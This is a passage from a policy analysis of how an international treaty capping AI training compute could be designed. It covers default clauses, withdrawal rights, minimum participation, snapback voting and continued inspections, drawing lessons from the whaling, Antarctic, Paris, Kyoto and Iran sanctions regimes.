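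The Protocol's mining ban is still under some pressure. Daily Maverick reports that a Russian ship has searched for oil and gas in the Southern Ocean since the ban took effect, and that Russia describes the work as scientific research, which Article 7 permits. A later Daily Maverick article (2025) quotes the Australian legal scholar Donald Rothwell, who thinks that American interest in mining or in a territorial claim could lead the United States to abandon the Antarctic Treaty itself. Some academics want the parties to remove the way out of the ban and make it unchangeable well before 2048, but that would need the consent of the countries most likely to want a way out.

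The ban has been easy to keep so far because the ice, distance and weather would make mining in Antarctica extremely expensive. Nobody has mined there commercially. The Protocol's survival since 1998 is therefore weak evidence that it would hold if mining became profitable.

### Paris: a ratchet on promises

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate pledge every five years, and each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the country's current one (Article 4). No international body can reject a weak pledge or penalize a country for a late one.

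Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by that September. By August 2026 the UN had received pledges from 154 countries, which produce 71% of global emissions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. If these countries meet their unconditional targets, global emissions will fall by 6% by 2035. If they also meet their conditional targets, the fall will be 9%. Scientists say limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of roughly 60% from the 2019 level.

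Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) similarly finds that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same projection as before the round of pledges closed. The group also says that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are undoing climate policies. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable.

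A country can obey the Paris ratchet and still do very little, because the rule compares its new pledge with its last one, not with the cuts the world needs. A government that promised a 20% cut last time can promise 21%. The rule also covers pledges, not emissions, so a government can leave its pledge unchanged while repealing the policies that would have fulfilled it. It can also withdraw from the agreement on a year's notice, as the United States has done twice.

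A ratchet can even make first promises weaker. Take a government that expects to cut emissions by 40% if clean technology becomes cheap and by 20% if it doesn't. If it could revise its pledge in both directions, it might promise 40% and lower it later if necessary. Under a ratchet, the government can't lower its pledge, so it is safer to promise 20%.

Defenders of the Paris Agreement reply that countries would not have joined under stricter terms, and that projected warming is lower than it was in 2015. Both points are fair, though cheap solar panels probably explain a good part of the improvement. The rule may also have discouraged some governments from openly weakening their pledges, but it has not made governments strengthen them nearly fast enough.

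For a compute limit, the same caution would work against safety. Two governments that don't know where the danger starts will tend to set a high limit if they can never raise it later. And because algorithms improve, a limit on the number of operations could become weaker in practice even if it can never be raised and both parties obey it.

### When a panel says yes and governments say no

In the invented treaty, the ceiling rises once a panel certifies that developers can control larger systems. A real treaty that said the parties would "consider" raising it after certification would repeat the whaling clause. Finke gives two reasons why governments might reject an expert council's findings. They may weigh the risks differently, for example by worrying more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or they may be more cautious or less cautious than the experts. A government that feared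 for jobs could accept that the larger systems were controllable and still vote against allowing them.

New conditions could also appear one after another. The IWC's members moved from catch limits to inspections, then to animal welfare and a code of conduct for scientific whaling. With AI, a certificate that systems can be controlled might be followed by demands for protection against misuse, and then for plans to support workers who lose their jobs. These demands would not necessarily be excuses to prolong the halt. People will learn about new risks during a halt, and a treaty that forbade them to act on what they learned would be dangerous.

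Raising the limits automatically would solve the problem of trust, but a mistake could be disastrous. If the IWC had set a quota too high, it could have lowered it the next season, with most of the whales still alive. If a panel wrongly certified that developers could control superintelligence, the error might be impossible to correct. Governments should probably keep the final decision, and the treaty should then say so, so that no party signs believing that a scientific result will be enough to lift the limits.

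### Parties that come to like the halt

A halt would give some groups a reason to prolong it. Companies that sell existing models would no longer fear a much stronger competitor. A country that was ahead when training stopped would keep its lead, at least nominally. Voters might get used to a slower pace and see no reason to give it up. Finke warns that some actors could spend money to keep the limits after development has become safe. He also examines a condition that requires a joint global AI project. If the limits could end only once a particular state had joined, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

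Such a change of mind can be justified. Australia helped negotiate the convention on Antarctic mining before deciding that mining there was wrong, and few people now regret that decision. A country might also conclude that it does not want superintelligence even if someone can make it safe. Considering safety alone, a halt that lasts too long is also better than one that ends too soon, because people miss out on benefits but do not lose control of an AI system.

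The harm comes when governments decide whether to sign. Suppose a government values a halt at 10 if it ends when the danger does and at −30 if it becomes permanent, and values having no treaty at 0. It will sign only if it puts the chance of a permanent halt below one in four. It has reason to guess higher because of the history of whaling, and because a treaty like MIRI's has unlimited duration and lets either of two governments refuse to raise the ceiling. A government that expected a race to end in catastrophe would rate having no treaty far below 0 and might sign anyway. The worry about permanence therefore mainly deters the governments that are least afraid of AI, including some that a treaty needs.

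The Antarctic exit clause would do little in an agreement between two countries. It helps when most governments adopt an amendment and a few refuse to ratify it. If the United States and China must both agree to raise the ceiling, a country that refuses would not be obstructing a majority. The clause would matter only if both leaders approved a change and one country then failed to ratify it, perhaps because of the US Senate.

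### Pressure from outside the limit

Both Japan's whalers and Russia's Antarctic surveyors worked under an exemption for science. Governments would be tempted to include a similar exemption in an AI treaty, since they would want researchers to study how to control stronger systems, and the most direct way to study a stronger system is to train one. A national laboratory could then describe a forbidden training run as safety research. If each government issued its own permits, as under the whaling convention, its rivals could stop the run only through a long legal dispute.

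The whaling ban also survived open defection much better than a compute limit could. Norway's catch did not restart the decline of whales elsewhere, and the whales that other countries spared stayed alive. With AI, one country that left the treaty and trained a system it could not control could endanger all the members. Exemptions like Norway's objection or Iceland's reservation would therefore be tolerable for small states with few chips, but would defeat the treaty's purpose if the United States or China had them.

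The whaling ban became easier to maintain over time, because fewer people wanted whale meat each decade and the fleets grew old. A halt on AI would become harder to maintain unless the treaty also restricted chips and research, because a forbidden training run would become cheaper every year and more countries would be able to afford one.

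## Which default protects safety without keeping states out?

The best default is the strictest one that the necessary states will accept. Governments will accept a strict default if they expect to meet the phase condition, want the next phase, and can leave if things go wrong. Drafters can also offer chips to members, bind each government only if its rival joins, and keep transparency measures in place when limits end. But none of this will persuade a government that thinks it is better off without limits, as the United States currently seems to.

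### When a state joins

A government that considers a phased treaty faces two possible futures. Either the parties meet the condition and move to the next phase, which is worth N to that government, or they don't, and it gets the default, which is worth D. Let q be the chance that they meet the condition, and O the value of staying out. The government joins if

qN + (1 − q)D ≥ O.

If we use invented values of q = 0.5, N = 10 and O = 4, then 5 + 0.5D must be at least 4, so D must be at least −2. The government would accept a default much worse than staying out because it has an even chance of getting a next phase it likes.

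| Default | D | Value of joining | Does the government join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Lapse | 3 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Holding default with a right to leave | 1 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Harsh automatic tightening with no right to leave | −4 | 3 | No |

A stall is worth as much to a government as staying out, because it involves no limits. A lapse is worth slightly less, because the government also loses declarations it found useful. A drafter would never choose directly between a stall and a holding default, since a stall follows a missed condition for tightening limits and a holding default follows a missed condition for lifting them, but the calculation is the same for both.

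The result depends heavily on q. If the government puts the chance of meeting the condition at only 0.2, D must be at least 2.5, so it refuses the holding default as well. At 0.8, D could be as low as −20. Governments are therefore most willing to accept strict defaults for conditions that everyone expects to meet, such as approval of a reporting form. They are least willing when the condition is something like proof that developers can control superintelligence, which is where a strict default would matter most.

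A harsh default can also raise q, because governments will work harder to avoid it. The automatic tightening in the table becomes acceptable once q reaches four-sevenths, or about 57%. The threat of tightening might raise q that far if only diplomatic effort is missing, but it would do much less if the parties were waiting for a scientific discovery.

### When one side prefers the default

Suppose one country leads in AI when the ceiling takes effect. It values the next phase at 10 but a lasting freeze at 12, because a freeze preserves its lead. If it can veto the certificate or keep asking for more studies, it will. So the probability q that the condition is met depends on the default D, and it falls if a country that can block the next phase prefers the default.

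The leader's rival may have assumed that q was 0.5 and expected to get 5.5 from the holding default in the table. Once it realises that the leader will always block the condition, it expects only 1 and stays out, since it needs q to be at least one-third to join. Without a treaty there is no freeze, so the leader loses too. The leader would do better to give up some of its power to block, perhaps by letting a panel with members from other countries decide. Even with q at one-third, the leader could expect more than 11.

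Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described a similar problem in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the classic model of the reversion point. In their model, an official who wants a large budget makes voters a single offer. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed reversion level. A voter who wants to spend 100, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept any budget up to 120 if the reversion level is 80, and up to 160 if it is 40. The official therefore gains from a fallback that the voter dislikes. But if the reversion level is 110, the voter rejects every increase. The leader in the AI example is like the voter in this last case, because the freeze already gives it more than the next phase would.

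In the budget model, the law fixes the reversion level and only one side makes offers. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would write the fallback themselves, and would probably argue over it as hard as they argue over the ceiling. Each government would want a fallback that its rival disliked more than it did itself.

Drafters could make delay less attractive to the leader by attaching a duty to the freeze. For example, the countries with the most chips might have to pay more into joint safety research for each year the condition remained unmet. If that cut the freeze's value to the leader from 12 to 9, the leader would have a reason to meet the condition. It might refuse to sign, though at these values it would still gain a lot by joining.

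### Harm to everyone else

The formula shows what a government will sign, which can be very different from what is safe. Its most serious omission is the harm to states outside the treaty. If the United States and China stalled and one of them lost control of an AI system, people in about 190 other countries could suffer, but N, D and O don't include their losses.

Suppose the harm to outsiders is 20 with no limits, 6 under the holding default, and 2 under either the harsh tightening or the next phase. With q = 0.5, the expected harm is 11 under a stall or a lapse and 4 under the holding default. The harsh tightening would reduce it to 2 if the government joined, but the government refuses, so the harm is 20. In this example, the strictest text therefore leads to the most harm, and the stall, which the government likes best, is almost three times as harmful to outsiders as the holding default.

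The model also treats each government as a single decision-maker that knows these values and keeps its promises. A government that underestimates the danger of a race will overestimate O. It will then reject a treaty that would benefit its own citizens, and no adjustment to the default corrects that mistake.

### A right to leave, with notice

A withdrawal clause makes a strict default less likely to deter states from joining. Suppose the government values ten years under the ceiling after a missed condition at −3, and ten years outside after leaving at 2. If it can't leave, joining is worth 3.5, and the government stays out. If it can leave with two years' notice, it would spend a fifth of the period under the ceiling and the rest outside. The default is then worth 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1, the figure in the table, so the government joins.

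A longer notice period does this government surprisingly little harm. It would accept up to eight years' notice if q is 0.5, but only four if q is 0.4. Notice also protects it, because its rival has to give the same notice.

*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on treaty design, reports that the average agreement in a random sample includes a withdrawal provision but usually no escape clause, which would let a state suspend a duty while remaining a member. Koremenos argues that governments tailor these clauses to the problem and tend to keep a way out when they fear uncertain outcomes.

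*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined notice periods in 86 agreements. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) summarises the result: notice tends to be longer where states are more tempted to cheat. An AI treaty would fall into that group. Finke notes that his proposed four months would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 for length, while MIRI's twelve months matches the fallback in the Vienna Convention.

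It is less clear whether notice affects who joins. Peacock and colleagues examined 619 environmental treaties. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were more than ten times as high for treaties with over twelve months' notice as for those with exactly twelve. For treaties with shorter notice, the odds were about a sixth as high. But only about a dozen of the treaties (2%) had more than twelve months' notice, and in data from 1994 to 2004 long notice had the opposite effect, so this evidence is a poor basis for choosing a notice period.

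In the same analysis, states were more likely to sign treaties with specific environmental duties, but much less likely, with about a seventh of the odds, to sign those that allowed sanctions or revocation for non-compliance. Negotiators may add sanctions mainly to treaties that states are already reluctant to join, so the sanctions might not be the cause. Still, this suggests that governments mind demanding duties less than punishment, which favours a holding default with an exit over one that tightens harshly and has no exit. The Antarctic mining ban also supports this choice, because its slow exit won over the United States.

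### Does leaving undo the limits?

One objection is that a ceiling with an exit protects people only until a government wants to race, which is when they need protection. Supporters of exit rights can reply that a state should have to give up its chips during the notice period, as in MIRI's draft, so that it could leave the treaty but not race straight away.

This makes it harder to persuade states to join the treaty. In the invented example, leaving was worth 2 to the government. Suppose it is worth only −1 if the government must first give up all its chips, or 1 if it must give up only those it acquired as a member.

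| Terms of exit | D | Lowest q at which the government joins |
|---|---|---|
| No right to leave | −3 | 54% |
| Two years' notice, keeping all chips | 1 | 33% |
| Two years' notice, giving up chips acquired as a member | 0.2 | 39% |
| Two years' notice, giving up all chips | −1.4 | 47% |

Letting states leave without any chips is still better than giving them no exit, but governments that think the condition has a 40% chance of being met would stay out. Some of them would join if they could leave with what they brought.

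It is harder to make a departing government hand anything over. In March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The notice period gave diplomats time to work, and after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The next month it announced that it was leaving after all, and said it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest. Many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal, as Finke points out, but this did not prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

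A duty to surrender its plutonium would probably have made little difference, because nobody could have collected it. A government determined to race could also refuse to hand over its chips in the first week of the notice period. That refusal would at least be a clear warning to the other members, who would have the rest of the period to respond. They could do much more if they already controlled something the departing state needed, such as new chips, spare parts, or data centres on their own territory. This would work against a country that imports its chips, but it would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design the leading ones, and perhaps against China as its own industry improves.

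Some duties could also continue after a state leaves. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, investments that foreign companies made before a state withdrew keep their legal protection for another 20 years. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors keep visiting data centres that a state built while it was a member. This would be harder to enforce, because investors can take a government to arbitration and try to seize its assets abroad, while inspectors still need to be let into the building.

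### Rewards for members

Benefits make joining more attractive without softening the default. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary. In the invented example, a benefit worth 2 in both futures would raise the value of joining under the harsh tightening from 3 to 5, and the government would join. Sanctions that reduced the value of staying out from 4 to 3 would be just enough.

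A state has less reason to block the condition if a benefit starts only with the next phase. Giving the leader extra chips throughout would make the freeze more valuable to it too. But a benefit worth 3 that starts only with the next phase raises that phase's value to the leader from 10 to 13, more than the 12 it gets from the freeze, so the leader stops blocking.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both kinds of incentive. It restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. But substitutes soon became available, and no government thought its security depended on the chemicals.

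Access to chips would matter more to governments, and cause more resentment. In September 2026 Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Countries outside the treaty might also have another source of AI technology. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. If China stayed outside a treaty and supplied other non-members, access to the treaty's chips would be a weaker reason to join. If both China and the United States were members, few countries would have another source of advanced chips.

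### If the rival stays out

So far the model does not include what other governments do. Suppose joining is worth 5.5 if the rival joins too, but −3 if the rival stays out and races ahead. If the two outcomes are equally likely, joining is worth 1.25 on average, so the government prefers to stay out, which is worth 4.

A minimum participation clause removes this risk because the treaty binds nobody until certain states have joined. The government gets 5.5 if the rival signs. If the rival doesn't, no limits apply and the government still gets 4, so it loses nothing by signing first.

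The clause gives power to any state whose ratification the treaty needs to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by industrial countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to ratify in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The nuclear test-ban treaty gives holdouts even more power because all 44 states on its list must ratify before it takes effect.

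For a compute limit, the list should probably include the United States and China and few, if any, other countries. A third country with many chips could still undermine the limit, but the two could pressure it together. If the list included ten countries, the last one to join could demand almost anything in return.

### When nobody votes to stop it

Negotiators can also make a strict default credible by reversing the vote. In most international bodies, a member that opposes a measure can block it. Under reversed voting, the measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it, so a member that wants the measure can veto attempts to stop it.

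The best-known example is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted UN sanctions. If a participant in the deal complained of serious violations, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, they returned. Britain or France could veto such a resolution, so either could restore the sanctions on its own, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

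Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. The right to use the snapback was due to expire on 18 October, which gave the Europeans a reason to act when they did.

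Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions came back, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to use the procedure. They say the remaining UN measures ended in October 2025, when Resolution 2231, which had put the deal into effect, expired. The voting rule seems to favour the Europeans, since sanctions returned after a participant's complaint unless a resolution stopped them. But it is reasonable to question whether a participant that had not kept its side of the deal could still complain, and no court has settled the matter.

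The dispute has had practical effects, because a state that thinks a default took effect unlawfully can refuse to help carry it out, even if it may have no power to stop it. In September 2026 Russia and China opposed reviving the committee that oversees the UN sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, although it received 11 votes (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, writes that the veto revived their argument that all UN measures had ended.

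Reversed voting would be harder to use against the leading AI powers than it was against Iran. Iran had no vote on the Security Council, and other countries could cut it off from trade. The United States and China would be both the voters and the targets. A government would also worry about false complaints. Suppose the next phase is worth 10, but there is a one-in-five chance that the rival ends it in bad faith and leaves the government with −4. The next phase is then worth 7.2 on average. With the holding default, that makes joining worth 4.1, which is barely enough for the government to join.

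The rule could be more useful for loosening a ceiling. The two governments might raise it for a one-year trial, after which the old ceiling would return unless both voted to keep the new one. A cautious government might agree to a trial even if it would refuse a permanent change. Unlike lifting sanctions, though, raising a ceiling can't be fully reversed, because developers keep what they have learned. If a company trained a dangerous system during the trial, the lower ceiling would only prevent the next one, so governments should use such trials for small increases.

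### Duties that fail separately

The sanctions on Iran returned because their opponents lacked the votes to stop them, but the experts' mandate needed a vote to continue. The two countries that could not block the sanctions in 2025 were therefore able to end the monitoring a year later. i24NEWS's *United Nations* (2026) notes that the sanctions remain in force. In an AI treaty, this would leave a ceiling without inspectors, which would be bad for any government that honestly complied.

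Drafters should aim to keep declarations and inspections going even if the ceiling lapses. Missile notifications are an encouraging example. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before test launches of long-range missiles. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped the notifications required by that treaty but said it would continue those under the 1988 agreement. The agreement was easy to keep, and it reduced the risk that either side would mistake a test for an attack.

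Negotiators have to separate transparency from the ceiling explicitly, because under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty leaves all of it unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. They could put transparency in its own treaty, with its own withdrawal clause, or specify that withdrawing from the ceiling does not end inspections. The inspectors' mandate should then continue until the parties vote to end it.

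Inspections should continue after the ceiling lapses, even though this could make a lapse more likely. If a lapse ended inspections too, fear of losing sight of each other's data centres might persuade both governments to renew the ceiling. Without that fear, a government that wants to race may be quicker to let it lapse. But a race is more dangerous when governments can't see each other's data centres, and inspections would also give them the records they'd need to agree on a new ceiling later.

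A government might still expel the inspectors when the ceiling ended. It could more easily justify keeping them if they protected company secrets and checked something it wanted to know, such as whether its rival was moving chips to military sites.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about binding limits

Neither the US nor China has publicly offered to accept a binding limit on its own AI development in these talks. Roytburg reports that President Trump, on the day of his September summit with Xi, wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Trump added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice).

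Standing next to Trump a few hours later, Xi said that AI development should always remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. But Xi attached no ceiling, inspection or date to that goal, so a government could endorse it and still reject every compute limit.

The official texts are equally cautious. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, and neither passage mentions a limit. The two sides also use different names for the talks. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls the talks an AI dialogue. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that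 after the November summit, the two governments had still not explained how their understanding on military AI would work.

Trump's statements suggest a high O, the value of staying out. If O is 8 instead of 4, and the next phase is still worth 10, D must be at least 6. A stall would be enough, because it involves no limits and so is also worth 8, but a holding default worth 1 would not. If the government values the next phase at less than 8, it will refuse even a stall, because the roadmap might lead to limits that it doesn't want. It could still join a dialogue that isn't meant to lead to a specific next phase, as the United States has done. A better default can't solve this problem, because the government first has to want the next phase more or think worse of a race.

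China may have different reasons for hesitating. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A holding default could preserve that gap, so Beijing might suspect that Washington, as the leader, prefers a freeze. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so chip access is an obvious benefit to offer in return for a limit. The United States would have to reverse its current policy to offer it.

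Some narrower duties may already pass the test. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. Neither the United States nor China would openly claim to gain much by staying out of such a ban, so they could let it continue with no end date. The incident channel could also have a default, with each country reporting any incident in which an AI system from one breaks into a computer network in the other until the two agree on which incidents count.
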